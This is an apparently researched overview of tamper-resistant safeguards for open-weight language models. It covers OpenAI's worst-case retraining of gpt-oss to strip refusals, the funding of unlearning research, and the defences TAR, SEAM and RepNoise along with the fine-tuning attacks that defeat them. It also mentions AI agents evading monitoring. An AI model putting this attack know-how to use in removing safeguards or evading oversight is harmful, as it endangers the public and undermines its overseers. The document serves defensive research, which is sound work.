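In biology, retraining raised scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. On the written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model scored above the researchers' approximate baseline for human experts. The retrained model was still worse than experts at finding errors in protocols.

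Retraining hardly helped with hacking, and the small gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error. The released model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too early on a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching published code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

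The researchers concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to what open-weight models could already do in biology, without substantially advancing the frontier. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, a summary published on 5 August 2025, says that these results contributed to the company's decision to release the model.

The comparison with other open-weight models was cautious because it made gpt-oss look relatively more dangerous. The researchers did not retrain the other models for harm or give them the same tools, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with them. But "worst case" means the worst that OpenAI's staff produced with the methods they tried, and they may have underestimated gpt-oss too. Their training sets were fairly small, their tools were simple, and they did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of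 the original training data.

They also tested a related precaution. Besides filtering out hazardous documents, OpenAI had cut several biology datasets by about half before training gpt-oss. It had not made those cuts for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. After the researchers trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, so the cuts had no substantial effect. The researchers suggest that an attacker might likewise gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology text. The test covers reducing the data on a subject, a much weaker measure than removing the subject, as O'Brien and colleagues tried to do.

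The cybersecurity findings have become outdated faster than the others. Wallace and colleagues wrote that all the models they had evaluated were well below the High level in cybersecurity. By 2026, NPR was reporting that the most advanced closed models were starting to get good at writing code to exploit the flaws they found, and that open-weight models were less than a year behind.

The researchers expected something like this. They warned that comparing each release only with existing models could hide a gradual rise to a dangerous level. They wrote that developers would probably need new methods to keep releases safe, such as ways to stop users from tuning a model towards certain tasks, and cited the paper that introduced TAR as an example. They also called for wider investment in society's resilience to biological and cyber threats.

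For OpenAI in 2025, the test was a substitute for tamper resistance. The retrained model was not dangerous enough by the company's standards to prevent release, so OpenAI could publish gpt-oss without a safeguard that survived retraining. A worse result would have given the company a reason to want such a safeguard, so more testing of this kind could create demand for tamper resistance.

### Related problems with paying customers

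**Fine-tuning services.** Customers pay to train models on computers run by providers such as Thinking Machines, and the providers have to stop customers from producing something harmful. It is unclear how much providers spend on this. The Financial Times reports that AI companies have spent millions of dollars on guardrails, but that figure covers every kind of safeguard.

Most of the safeguards a provider pays for are useless against someone who holds the weights, because measures such as inspecting the training data depend on the provider running the training. A change to the model itself would carry over better to open-weight models, and providers have some reason to want one, because inspection can miss harmful data that an attacker has disguised. But a provider would reasonably test that change against the short training jobs it allows. An attacker with the weights isn't bound by the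 provider's limits, so success on the service would be weak evidence that the change would protect an open-weight model.

The medical software firm from the earlier example has a modest reason to want safeguards that survive a customer's own training, but there is little evidence that anyone pays for them separately. Discord, for example, put its effort into a filter.

An attacker chooses the training that damages a safeguard most, so a method that withstands accidental damage can still fail immediately under attack. A safeguard that withstood deliberate attacks would probably survive most accidents too, but it would be useful to a firm only if the firm could still teach the model what it needed.

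**Unlearning for privacy or copyright.** The developer is the one with a reason to pay, because it may face legal claims from people whose details the model reveals or publishers whose text the model reproduces. Companies have funded some of the privacy work, which Delaney and colleagues left out of their count of safety papers. It is less clear whether companies also pay to unlearn copyrighted text.

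The methods may overlap with those for removing hazardous knowledge, but the tasks differ. A person's address may appear in only a handful of documents, whereas knowledge of virology is spread over thousands, and much of it follows from ordinary biology. An attacker also gains little by restoring a missing novel, because retraining the model on it requires already having the text. Someone who retrains a model on virology papers may lack the skill to use them and want the model to supply it.

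As with hazardous knowledge, keeping the information out of a model's answers may be enough while the model stays closed, but brief retraining might bring it back once the weights are public. If a regulator required developers to erase the information rather than just suppress it, open-weight developers would have a commercial reason to pay for unlearning that survives retraining, and some of that work could help with hazardous knowledge.

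A company that sells access to a closed model has reason to protect the weights, since a thief could run the model without paying. The same company might want to install its model on a customer's own machines but stop the customer from retraining it in ways the licence doesn't allow. Both the thief and the customer would hold the weights, just as someone who downloads an open-weight model does, so a technique that resists retraining would carry over most directly to this market.

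It isn't clear that any company has bought such a technique. Keeping the weights secret is a simpler protection, though a developer that publishes its model can't use it. The owner of a closed model would also accept a much cruder result, such as a stolen model that stops working whenever anyone retrains it. That result would make Inkling's fine-tuning service useless, because its customers pay to retrain the model.

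## Who has funded the research and what they asked for

Three funders have publicly asked researchers for safeguards that survive changes to a model's weights: the AI Safety Fund in 2024, Open Philanthropy in 2025 and Thinking Machines in 2026. Each also invited work on other subjects, so only a small part of the money they announced went to this problem. Nearly all the identifiable awards funded work on unlearning.

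### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund began in October 2023 with a little over $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the fund's backers. These four AI companies also founded the Forum, an industry body for safety work. The charitable backers include Schmidt Sciences, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Forum does not say how much each donor gave.

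In its first funding round in April 2024, the AI Safety Fund invited selected researchers to develop ways of evaluating advanced models. It turned to defences that November, when it published two open calls. Its request for proposals on biosecurity, *RFP* (2024), listed six themes. Four were about measuring danger, such as whether a model could help someone obtain a pathogen or hide the making of a weapon. The other two were unlearning and tamper resistance.

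The fund wanted unlearning methods that remove hazardous biological knowledge and withstand both hostile prompts and fine-tuning. It said existing methods were typically vulnerable to both. For tamper resistance, it asked for models "with biosecurity guardrails that cannot be easily bypassed", because people who can customise a model can also tune it for harmful purposes. The only background reading it suggested on tamper resistance was the paper that introduced TAR.

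Projects could last no more than a year and had to focus on frontier models or related tools. The fund linked to a definition of a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. This focus suits tests of leading chatbots better than early work on a new defence, which researchers often try first on a small model, such as the version of Llama that Che and colleagues attacked. A year is also a short time to invent a defence and then have other people try to break it.

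The fund planned 8 to 10 grants of $350,000 to $600,000 each, for a total of $2.8 million to $6 million. A second AI Safety Fund *RFP* (2024), on cybersecurity, shared this budget and had four themes, none of them about tamper resistance or unlearning. An even split across the ten themes in both RFPs would have given those two subjects a combined $560,000 to $1.2 million.

In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients, who had received more than $5 million between them, but researchers working on tamper resistance may have received none of it. None of the 11 project titles mentions tamper resistance, unlearning or open-weight models, and seven describe tests, benchmarks or other kinds of measurement. The fund chose the recipients from over 100 proposals, some of which answered separate calls for work on AI agents and synthetic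 content.

The grant with the closest title, "Quantifying the Safety-Adversary Gap in Large Language Models", went to FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. In July 2025, Dombrowski, Bowen and two colleagues published *The Safety Gap Toolkit* through FAR.AI. They point out that bad actors can easily strip safeguards from open-weight models, and offer tools for evaluating the dangers this exposes. The similar titles suggest that the grant supported this work, but don't prove it.

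A project's title doesn't describe everything it does, so one of the 11 could include some work on defences. It is also unclear whether the fund rejected good proposals on tamper resistance or received hardly any. The fund had offered to show strong applications to other charitable donors, so a rejected team might have found money elsewhere.

By June 2025, the fund had already paid for two sets of biosecurity test questions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes 322 questions from SecureBio on troubleshooting virus experiments and about 1,000 prompts from the company Nemesys Insights on bacterial threats. Researchers could use these to test how dangerous a model becomes after tampering. The Forum and the non-profit Sentinel Bio were also paying for a laboratory study of whether an AI model helps novices complete a biological procedure. The result would help estimate *S*,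 the harm to others that a safeguard might prevent in the invented example, because a safeguard prevents less harm if the model would not have helped a novice anyway.

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which all publish open-weight models, have contributed to a joint fund, so the claim that industry neglects tamper resistance needs qualifying. A joint fund is a sensible way to pay for research that each company could otherwise leave to its competitors. But the fund's awards don't suggest that much of the companies' money went to tamper resistance, and its choice of themes doesn't show what the companies wanted, because it describes itself as independent of its donors.

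Control of the fund has since moved closer to the companies. The Meridian Institute, which originally ran the fund, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks in AI safety and security.

### Open Philanthropy's call for robust unlearning

In early 2025, Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, opened a much larger programme. Its *Request for Proposals* announced about $40 million for technical AI safety research over five months, with more available if enough good applications arrived. The funder listed 21 research areas and expected most grants to fall between $50,000 and $5 million. It described the call as partly a test of demand for such funding.

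One of the 21 areas was "robust unlearning". The funder did not mark it as one of its eight favourites, but did mention unlearning as a possible application under one of them, which covered practical uses of access to a model's inner workings.

In its guide for applicants, Open Philanthropy gave two reasons for wanting better unlearning. A developer could remove a model's knowledge of virology so that the model would not enable more people to build biological weapons. A developer could also remove information about how AI companies monitor their systems, which might make it harder for an AI agent to evade that monitoring. The second reason reflects the main worry behind the call, that AI systems might develop goals that conflict with those of their developers and users. Open Philanthropy cited three studies as evidence that existing methods "utterly fail" to remove the information.

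Open Philanthropy therefore set a strict test, based on work by Deeb and Roger. Suppose researchers try to erase 1,000 facts from a model (the numbers here are invented). They give a team of attackers the weights and 800 of the facts. The attackers may retrain the model on those 800 however they like, and the researchers then question it about the other 200. If the model answers correctly, those 200 facts must still have been in the weights, since the attackers never supplied them.

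Open Philanthropy's test is a good way to tell whether a method removes knowledge or merely hides it, but it is easier to meet than what the AI Safety Fund asked for. The attackers in the test do not have the information that was removed. A real attacker may have virology papers and can use them to teach the model the subject, as O'Brien and colleagues did when they attacked their filtered models. A method could pass the test and still give little protection against that.

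Open Philanthropy chose its definition partly with the theft of a closed model in mind, and its description of the area does not discuss models that developers publish deliberately. The results should still apply to open-weight models. A model that only refuses to reveal what it knows would fail the test, so Open Philanthropy was not asking for refusals that survive retraining. In another area, it invited new ways to make a model follow its safety rules, but it did not require them to work against someone who can change the weights.

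Two awards under the call match the unlearning area. Both came from Good Ventures, a foundation that makes grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. In May 2025 it granted $584,108 over two years for work led by Virginia Smith and Steven Wu, according to its *Carnegie Mellon University — Robust AI Unlearning Techniques* (2025). It also gave $484,000 over two years to a team from three universities, according to its *Michigan State University — Robust AI Unlearning Techniques*. That grant supports three professors, Sijia Liu, Shiyu Chang and Mingyi Hong, and three graduate students. OptimAI Lab (2025), a research group taking part, also dates the award to May 2025 and says the team will develop both theory and algorithms.

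The two grants total $1,068,108, or 2.7% of the $40 million. An even split would have given each of the 21 areas about $1.9 million, so unlearning received a little over half of that, unless there were other grants for it.

The missing star may not have mattered much. Encoded reasoning, in which a model's written reasoning carries a hidden meaning, was one of the favourites, yet Good Ventures' list of grants tagged "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" shows two awards for it in June 2025 that total only $462,614. Such comparisons are rough, because one good applicant with an expensive project can change an area's total.

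Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* still includes technical safeguards among the aims of its grants. That category is broad enough to include tamper resistance, but naming it does not commit Coefficient Giving to funding tamper-resistance research.

### Science funders and government institutes

Liu, who leads Michigan State's part of that project, has also won support for unlearning research from two science funders. Michigan State University's *Research Roundup* (2025) reports that he will use $268,000 from the US National Science Foundation in a four-year project with researchers at Stanford and Wayne State, though this may be only Michigan State's share of the grant. The project is meant to make language models forget harmful or misleading information without losing their other abilities, and it covers privacy as well as safety.

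The other grant comes from Schmidt Sciences, one of the AI Safety Fund's charitable backers. Schmidt Sciences' page *Sijia Liu* lists him as a recipient under its Science of Trustworthy AI programme. According to UT Austin, whose researchers are taking part, the team wants to remove dangerous information both from a reasoning model's answers and from the intermediate steps it writes out first. A model that no longer gives the information in its answers may still produce it in those steps. Neither organisation states the size of the grant.

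Three of the four identified grants for unlearning involve the same researcher. That may reflect his record in the subject, but it suggests the field is small. The grants may also pay for overlapping work, so there may be fewer separate attempts at the problem than there are grants.

Government institutes have run larger programmes that are less directly connected to tamper resistance. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, runs the Alignment Project, a grant programme. The institute says £27 million is available, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Microsoft and Australia's AI Safety Institute are also partners. In its first round, the project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and selected 60 grantees.

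Alignment research mostly tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend, which need not involve tampering, though one or more of the 60 projects may deal with it. The £27 million covers the whole programme, so counting it as money for tamper resistance would be a serious exaggeration.

The institute's other programme, which is less directly related to tamper resistance, funds work to protect infrastructure and social systems into which people are introducing AI. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* announced 20 awards of up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total. This work could reduce the damage from a misused open-weight model even if nobody finds a lasting safeguard, so funders could support it instead of tamper-resistance research or alongside it.

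### Computing credits from an open-weight developer

Thinking Machines made the most detailed request so far for tamper-resistant training when it announced grants in August 2026. The company wants safeguards that survive both attackers' attempts to remove them by fine-tuning and customers' ordinary training, which might wear them away. It suggests training the model against simulated attacks, and a key test is whether the safeguards also withstand kinds of attack left out of that training. It also wants to know how resistance changes with a model's size and design.

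The company lists two other research directions relevant to the same problem: better software for finding hazardous documents in training data without discarding large amounts of harmless science, and a way to estimate how far a safeguard weakens as an attacker uses more time, data or effort. It also hopes researchers will learn to predict the results of expensive experiments from cheap ones.

Thinking Machines invites negative results, including proofs of impossibility, saying they would help establish the limits of lasting safeguards. This is useful in a field where failed defences are hard to publish and weak ones can look strong until somebody attacks them properly. A negative result would also have some value to the company, because a developer could more easily defend releasing a model without lasting safeguards if they were shown to be impossible. Critics could use the same finding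 to argue against releasing dangerous models at all.

The grants are credits for Tinker, the company's fine-tuning service, so they probably cost the company less than their face value, and they do not pay anyone's salary. The largest grant, $50,000, would pay for nearly 500 attacks like the one on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which cost roughly $100. Tinker's prices may differ, but a grant of this size could clearly pay for a lot of testing.

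Credits for a fine-tuning service are less suitable for research on some of the defences. To test whether filtering the original training data works, researchers ultimately have to train a model from scratch, which the service doesn't allow. They could still use the credits to build a better filter, or to attack a model that somebody else trained on filtered data.

The programme is evidence that Thinking Machines, an open-weight developer, sees some value in tamper resistance, but it is weaker evidence that the company would pay the full cost. Thinking Machines supplies only the computation, while others supply the staff and take the risk that the research fails. The computation could still be valuable to a university team whose salaries a charity or government already covers.

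Small projects can struggle to raise even modest sums. In 2026 Mangal, a research engineer at a British AI security company, asked for $13,400 on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects. He wanted to spend three or four months measuring how fine-tuning weakens the safeguards of more than 20 open-weight models, and to publish the results as an index, which might help buyers tell good safeguards from bad ones. Mangal reported $2,000 from BlueDot Impact in July, while his request on Manifund showed no bids. Donors may have had doubts about this plan, so one unfilled request is weak evidence about wider demand.

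### An estimate of the money awarded

Three of the unlearning grants have published sums:

| Award | Sum | Length | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon, from Good Ventures | $584,108 | 2 years | $292,054 |
| Michigan State and partners, from Good Ventures | $484,000 | 2 years | $242,000 |
| Michigan State, from the National Science Foundation | $268,000 | 4 years | $67,000 |
| Total | $1,336,108 | | $601,054 |

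Including the FAR.AI and Schmidt Sciences grants could raise the total to about $2.5 million. This assumes that FAR.AI received $600,000, the most that the AI Safety Fund's November 2024 calls allowed, and that the Schmidt Sciences grant was as large as Carnegie Mellon's. In June 2025, Good Ventures gave more than that total, $3.39 million, to a single project at the University of California, Berkeley, to test AI models' hacking abilities.

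Both figures cover only identified grants, and the true total is probably higher. Researchers may have used general grants for this work, and the subject of other awards may not be clear from their titles. Ten full Thinking Machines grants for tamper-resistant training would add $500,000 in credits.

Grant records also omit the work that organisations do with their own staff. OpenAI employees carried out the worst-case tests of gpt-oss, and EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, worked with other institutions on the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues describe. The salaries and computing costs of such projects could easily exceed the grants in the table, so the field may have spent well over $2.5 million.

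## Training a model to resist later modification

TAR, the defence that Che and colleagues attacked, is one of several methods for training a finished model further so that later harmful training fails. Refusal training shapes how a model behaves with its present weights, while these methods also try to control how it would behave after an attacker changed those weights.

### Self-destructing models

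The idea comes from *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022). Henderson and colleagues argued that developers should plan for attackers who have the weights, because even models with restricted access can leak. They wanted a model that stayed useful for its intended tasks but gave an attacker no head start on a harmful one. In simplified form, they measured the head start like this:

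head start = best score starting from the released model − best score starting from random weights

In both cases the attacker has the same small set of examples and keeps the best result from the fine-tuning settings they are able to try. If the released model gives the attacker no head start, or puts them behind, they might as well train a new model. An attacker with plenty of examples could learn the task either way, and the released model would mainly save them computation. Henderson and colleagues also defined a measure for that case but left testing it to later work.

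Their experiment used BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and a collection of professional biographies. They wanted the model to identify a person's profession but not their gender. They first replaced all the pronouns with "they" or "their", because otherwise even a model with random weights could learn to identify gender from ten examples.

The researchers then repeated one procedure 50,000 times. They trained a copy of the model for a few steps to identify gender, measured how well it did, and changed the original model's weights so that a copy trained the same way would do worse. Meanwhile, they kept training the original model to identify professions. They also had to account for a model that always gives the wrong gender, since an attacker could reverse its answers to get the right ones.

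To test the model, the researchers fine-tuned it to identify gender for up to 1,000 steps, trying 50 combinations of settings. The model did hardly better than one with random weights, although the simulated fine-tuning used to train its resistance had lasted only 16 steps. An older method, which removed information about gender from the model's internal signals without simulating any fine-tuning, made no apparent difference once the researchers fine-tuned the model.

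So simulating the attack seems to have been essential. But the developer has to identify the harmful task in advance and collect examples of it. The researchers also trained directly for the one useful task they tested, and did not establish whether the model could still learn others. A chatbot has to keep thousands of abilities, some of them similar to the one the developer wants to block.

### How TAR works

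Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues adapted the idea to chatbots in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), using a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). Their corrected version (2025) has the same title but makes weaker claims.

TAR starts with an ordinary safeguard, which need not resist tampering. For hazardous knowledge, the researchers trained the model to produce random activations on hazardous text, while training it normally on other text. For refusals, they started with a model that already had refusal training.

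They then ran many rounds of tamper-resistance training. In each round they copied the model and attacked the copy with 64 steps of harmful fine-tuning. For biology they alternated among six attacks, which combined three arrangements of training text with two sizes of adjustment to the weights. They measured how well the attack had worked on hazardous text that it had not used. They then discarded the copy and adjusted the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less.

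The training looks for weights that make this sum as small as possible:

λ₁ × average of *T*(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × *K*(θ)

- θ stands for the model's weights, and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack that began from θ. The average covers the different simulated attacks.
- *T* is the tamper-resistance loss. It is low if the safeguard still works after the attack.
- *K* is the retention loss. It is low if the original, unattacked model still predicts ordinary text well and its activations on that text have stayed close to what they were before this stage of training.
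- λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each goal counts. For biology the researchers used 4 and 1.

Tamirisa and colleagues defined *T* as the model's entropy with a minus sign, so that training, which makes *T* small, maximises entropy. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its predictions over all possible next tokens. A model with maximum entropy treats every token as equally likely, so it can only guess. This worked better than making the attacker's error as large as possible, which Henderson and colleagues had tried. When Tamirisa and colleagues did that with a chatbot, the error rose sharply during the first few steps of the attack but was low again by the later ones. For refusals they used a different *T*, which is low if the attacked model still prefers a refusal to a harmful answer.

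To illustrate one round with invented numbers, suppose the hazardous text could continue with any of four tokens, and the model initially gives each a probability of 25%. The simulated attack changes one of the model's weights from 2.00 to 2.30, and the attacked copy gives the correct token a probability of 70% and the other three 10% each. Entropy falls from 1.39, the maximum for four tokens, to 0.94, so *T* is −0.94, whereas the developer wants −1.39.

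The developer next works out the gradient for each goal, meaning how fast the loss rises as the weight increases. Say the gradient of *T*, measured at the attacked value of 2.30, is +0.5, so a lower weight would make the attack less effective. The gradient of *K*, measured at the original 2.00, is −1.2, so a higher weight would help with ordinary text. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is

2.00 − 0.1 × (4 × 0.5 + 1 × (−1.2)) = 1.92

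Without the retention loss it would have been 1.80. The next round starts from 1.92 with a fresh attack.

The example uses a shortcut that Tamirisa and colleagues also used. They measured the gradient of *T* on the attacked copy but applied it to the original weights, as if the attack had shifted the weights by a fixed amount. An exact calculation would have traced how each original weight affected all 64 steps. They also checked the copy at several points during one attack instead of running separate attacks of different lengths.

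Even so, the training simulated 64 attack steps for each of its 750 changes to the model, or 48,000 steps in total. The researchers used eight of NVIDIA's high-end A100 processors for a model with 8 billion parameters. They do not give the running time, but they list the cost of scaling up to larger models as a limitation. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is about 15 times as large.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, provided much of the computing, and the researchers also used a supercomputer through a programme that the US National Science Foundation supports. The identified grants for unlearning do not include this computing support.

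### TAR's original results

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Che and colleagues also used later. They made separate defended models for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They attacked the biology model in 26 ways and the other two in 24 ways each, typically for 500 training steps, and ran each attack three times. The attacks differed in their training text, the size and timing of their adjustments, and whether they changed all the weights or trained only a small set of added weights.

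The table gives the scores on the WMDP questions for each subject. General knowledge means MMLU without the questions closest to that subject.

| Subject | General knowledge, original | General knowledge, TAR | Hazardous knowledge, original | TAR, before attack | TAR, average after attack | RMU, average after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 67.3% | 54.7% | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 64.9% |
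| Chemistry | 68.2% | 56.5% | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 46.0% |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2% | 60.7% | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 42.2% |

After the attacks, RMU had lost most of its effect in all three subjects, while TAR kept average accuracy fairly close to the 25% expected from guessing. The biology result is the most informative because the original model scored much lower in the other two subjects, so an attacker had less to recover there.

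An attacker can try several methods and keep the best result, though, so an average is a poor guide to what an attacker could achieve. In biology, 18 of the 26 attacks left the score at 30% or lower. The other eight raised it to between 43% and 68%, and the most effective one nearly restored the original 70.5%. That attack trained a small add-on, which none of the simulated attacks had done. Some of the other successful attacks changed the weights by smaller amounts than the simulated ones.

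TAR was more resistant to attacks that used unfamiliar text. Two attacks used a collection of hazardous biology papers that the researchers had left out of the training, and both ended at 24%. Although the simulated attacks in training lasted only 64 steps, the defence held for around 500. Across simulated attacks of 8 to 64 steps, longer simulations produced longer-lasting resistance. A developer may therefore be able to increase resistance by using more computation, at least against the kinds of attack it thinks to simulate.

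One experiment shows how much the choice of simulated attacks matters. An early version of TAR failed against attacks that combined ordinary and hazardous text in separate phases. Adding a similar attack to the simulations lowered the average score after those attacks from 58.7% to 29.7%, and the average across all 26 attacks from 44.9% to 35.2%. Tamirisa and colleagues take this as evidence that developers can fix weaknesses as they find them. With an open-weight model, developers can do this only before release.

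The results for refusals were much weaker. After five attacks using 541 examples of harmful conversations, the TAR model complied with an average of 63.9% of harmful requests, against 72.5% for the original. This gain against tampering was small, and the model was worse in other ways. Before any tampering, it complied with 31.4% of requests that used jailbreaks, more than twice the original's 14.7%, and its score for conversation on MT-Bench fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

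The 2024 version of the paper claimed resistance to thousands of steps of fine-tuning and reported attacks of up to 5,000 steps. Other researchers then found that the outcome of a 1,000-step attack depended on the order of its data. Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to a bug that made the test attacks reuse data orders from training. The final version claims resistance to hundreds of steps.

The team also discovered that their ordinary training text contained a lot of hazardous material, which had left the model open to attack through prompts. They cleaned the data and trained new models. The average biology score after attack was 31.3% in the first paper and 35.2% in the second, though the list of attacks also changed. At least one of these problems was found only through outside scrutiny, even though the team had already attacked its own model in 28 ways.

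### What TAR costs in ordinary ability

TAR lowered general-knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the three subjects. That is a serious loss for a developer whose users can download a rival model for free. Each model was protected in only one subject. A developer would probably want protection in all three, and it is unknown how much general knowledge a model would lose as a result.

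The researchers trained several versions of the biology model, and comparing them helps explain where the loss comes from.

| Version | General knowledge | Hazardous biology, before attack | Hazardous biology, average after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Initial safeguard only | 59.7% | 27.3% | 61.6% |
| Tamper-resistance training only | 62.5% | 47.3% | 35.5% |
| Both, with λ₁ = 1 | 62.5% | 29.3% | 39.9% |
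| Both, with λ₁ = 4 | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

The initial safeguard on its own lowered general knowledge by 7.6 points and mostly failed under attack. The simulated attacks made the protection last. The version with λ₁ = 1 seems to offer the best tradeoff, because it lost 4.8 points of general knowledge and still held the average after attack to 39.9%. Raising λ₁ to 4 lowered that average by another 4.7 points but reduced general knowledge by a further 7.8 points.

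These figures probably understate the damage, because MMLU does not measure the loss of fluency that Che and colleagues found. Tamirisa and colleagues tested the refusal model's conversational ability but left measuring the full effect on ability to later work.

The researchers checked whether users could still fine-tune the defended models. Training on economics raised the biology model's score on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its score on hazardous questions rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. But when TAR blocks an attack, the model's general knowledge also suffers. The researchers therefore warn that users must keep hazardous material out of their own training data, or the resulting model may be poor.

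Economics is an easy case because it has little in common with virology. The medical software firm from the earlier example would train on patient records, some of which describe infections. It would need to know how closely its data could relate to the blocked subject before the model began to deteriorate, and the economics test doesn't measure that.

### SEAM: making harmful training damage the whole model

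The damage to a successfully defended model is a side effect of TAR, but Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) made it the purpose of their method, SEAM. In *Self-Destructive Language Models*, they aimed to leave an attacker who removed the refusals with a model too damaged to use.

SEAM works on two gradients. One comes from harmful questions with harmful answers, and the other from ordinary questions with ordinary answers. Fine-tuning moves the weights against the gradient of whatever examples the attacker uses. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, a step that improves the harmful answers makes the ordinary answers worse. For a small step, the change in the ordinary loss is approximately

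−(step size) × (length of harmful gradient) × (length of ordinary gradient) × *s*

Here *s* is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the gradients point the same way and −1 if they point opposite ways. If, for illustration, the step size is 0.1, the gradients have lengths 1 and 2, and *s* is −0.5, the ordinary loss rises by 0.1. If *s* were +0.5, the loss would fall by 0.1 and the attacker would get a slightly better model.

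The training minimises *U* + α*P* + β*s*, where α and β again weight the second and third terms. *U* falls as the model gets worse at producing harmful answers, which increases the number of damaging steps an attacker needs. *P* is the loss on harmful questions paired with refusals. It keeps the model stable, and without it the model's ordinary ability fell almost to the level of guessing.

Calculating exactly how *s* changes with the weights would involve every pair of weights, because the gradients also change when the weights do. This is impractical for a model with billions of weights. Wang and colleagues instead estimated the change by shifting the weights very slightly and comparing the gradients before and after. They proved a limit on the error that shrinks as the shift gets smaller, but in practice a shift that was too small also gave bad results.

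Most tests of SEAM used Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023. The standard attack used 1,000 harmful examples and 250 steps, and stronger versions adjusted the model more at each step. The harmfulness score in the table comes from a program that judges the model's answers, and general ability is the average score on four standard tests. Each figure is an average over 20 runs.

| Size of adjustments | Harmfulness, original | Harmfulness, SEAM | General ability, original | General ability, SEAM |
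|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 47.3% | 2.6% | 51.7% | 47.9% |
| 2.5 times | 77.5% | 3.1% | 50.6% | 42.7% |
| 4 times | 80.4% | 5.5% | 49.7% | 39.3% |
| 5 times | 78.8% | 0.2% | 49.8% | 25.8% |
| 10 times | 79.5% | 0.0% | 50.2% | 26.6% |

The SEAM model mostly kept its refusals under weak attacks and collapsed under strong ones. SEAM reduced ordinary ability much less than TAR had. Before any attack, the model averaged 50.8% on general ability, compared with 51.6% for the original. It also wrongly refused fewer harmless requests, 16% against 24%. Users could fine-tune it for several ordinary tasks about as well as the original, and training it on sensitive but harmless questions did not make it collapse.

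That last result would matter to the medical firm, but the cost figures for TAR and SEAM are not directly comparable. Wang and colleagues used an older, weaker model and protected its refusals to a broad range of harmful questions. They did not test whether SEAM could block access to expert knowledge of biology, which is where TAR did best.

Some harder tests of SEAM gave less reassuring results. An attack counted as successful if harmfulness exceeded 10% while general ability stayed above 30%. In one test, a model was trained with SEAM on seven categories of harm and attacked with examples from the remaining categories. The weakest attack succeeded, with harmfulness at 11.7% and general ability at 49.7%. The original model reached 27.1% harmfulness under the same attack, so SEAM still helped. In another test, a fifth of the attack data was harmful and the rest was ordinary. Harmfulness reached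 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for the original model, but the SEAM model did not collapse.

The mixed data may point to a general weakness. SEAM depends on harmful training reducing the model's ordinary abilities, and an attacker can try to preserve them. Wang and colleagues tried a few such attacks and report that SEAM withstood them, but they list attacks of this kind as a subject for further research.

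A collapsed model is also only a small setback for the attacker. Wang and colleagues found such a model extremely hard to restore, but the attacker can start again from the original download with gentler settings. They lose only the computation for one failed run, which lasted 250 steps in these experiments.

### Representation noising

Rosati and colleagues introduced a third approach in 2024, called representation noising (RepNoise). They trained the model so that its activations on harmful material resembled random noise, which would leave little structure for fine-tuning on harmful examples to build on. RMU and the initial safeguard in TAR use similar ideas.

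The noise method doesn't require simulating an attack, so the developer doesn't have to guess which settings an attacker will use. But the developer must still supply examples of the harm, and the training doesn't check whether the noise survives fine-tuning. In TAR, the initial safeguard mostly did not survive fine-tuning.

Wang and colleagues compared gradients from harmful and ordinary examples in a model trained with RepNoise. The harmful gradients looked scattered, as the method intends, but they were not well separated from the ordinary ones. Over many batches, they still added up to a direction useful to an attacker. Wang and colleagues think this explains why RepNoise fails when an attacker uses more examples or larger adjustments.

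Tamirisa and colleagues also tested a RepNoise model in their refusal experiments. After fine-tuning, it complied with 74.5% of harmful requests, up from 18.8%. Both groups were promoting their own methods and had a reason to want RepNoise to do badly, but their findings agree.

### What the researchers assume about attackers

Tamirisa and colleagues assume that an attacker won't spend a large part of the model's original training cost, since that much money could buy a new model without safeguards. This is reasonable, but it still allows a very wide range of budgets between the cost of 500 fine-tuning steps and the cost of training a new model. Wallace and colleagues assumed a budget in that range, millions of dollars, when they attacked gpt-oss.

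TAR and SEAM both train the model to resist attackers who fine-tune it on examples of the answers they want. Wallace and colleagues relied mainly on reinforcement learning, which doesn't require example answers. Defences like TAR and SEAM might still work against reinforcement learning if all harmful training has to move the weights in similar directions. But TAR struggled against a different way of fine-tuning on the same text, so it would be unwise to count on that.

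All these methods also require the developer to decide in advance what counts as harmful. This is feasible for a subject such as virology, where the developer can collect papers, but harder for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders use the same knowledge.

### Newer variants

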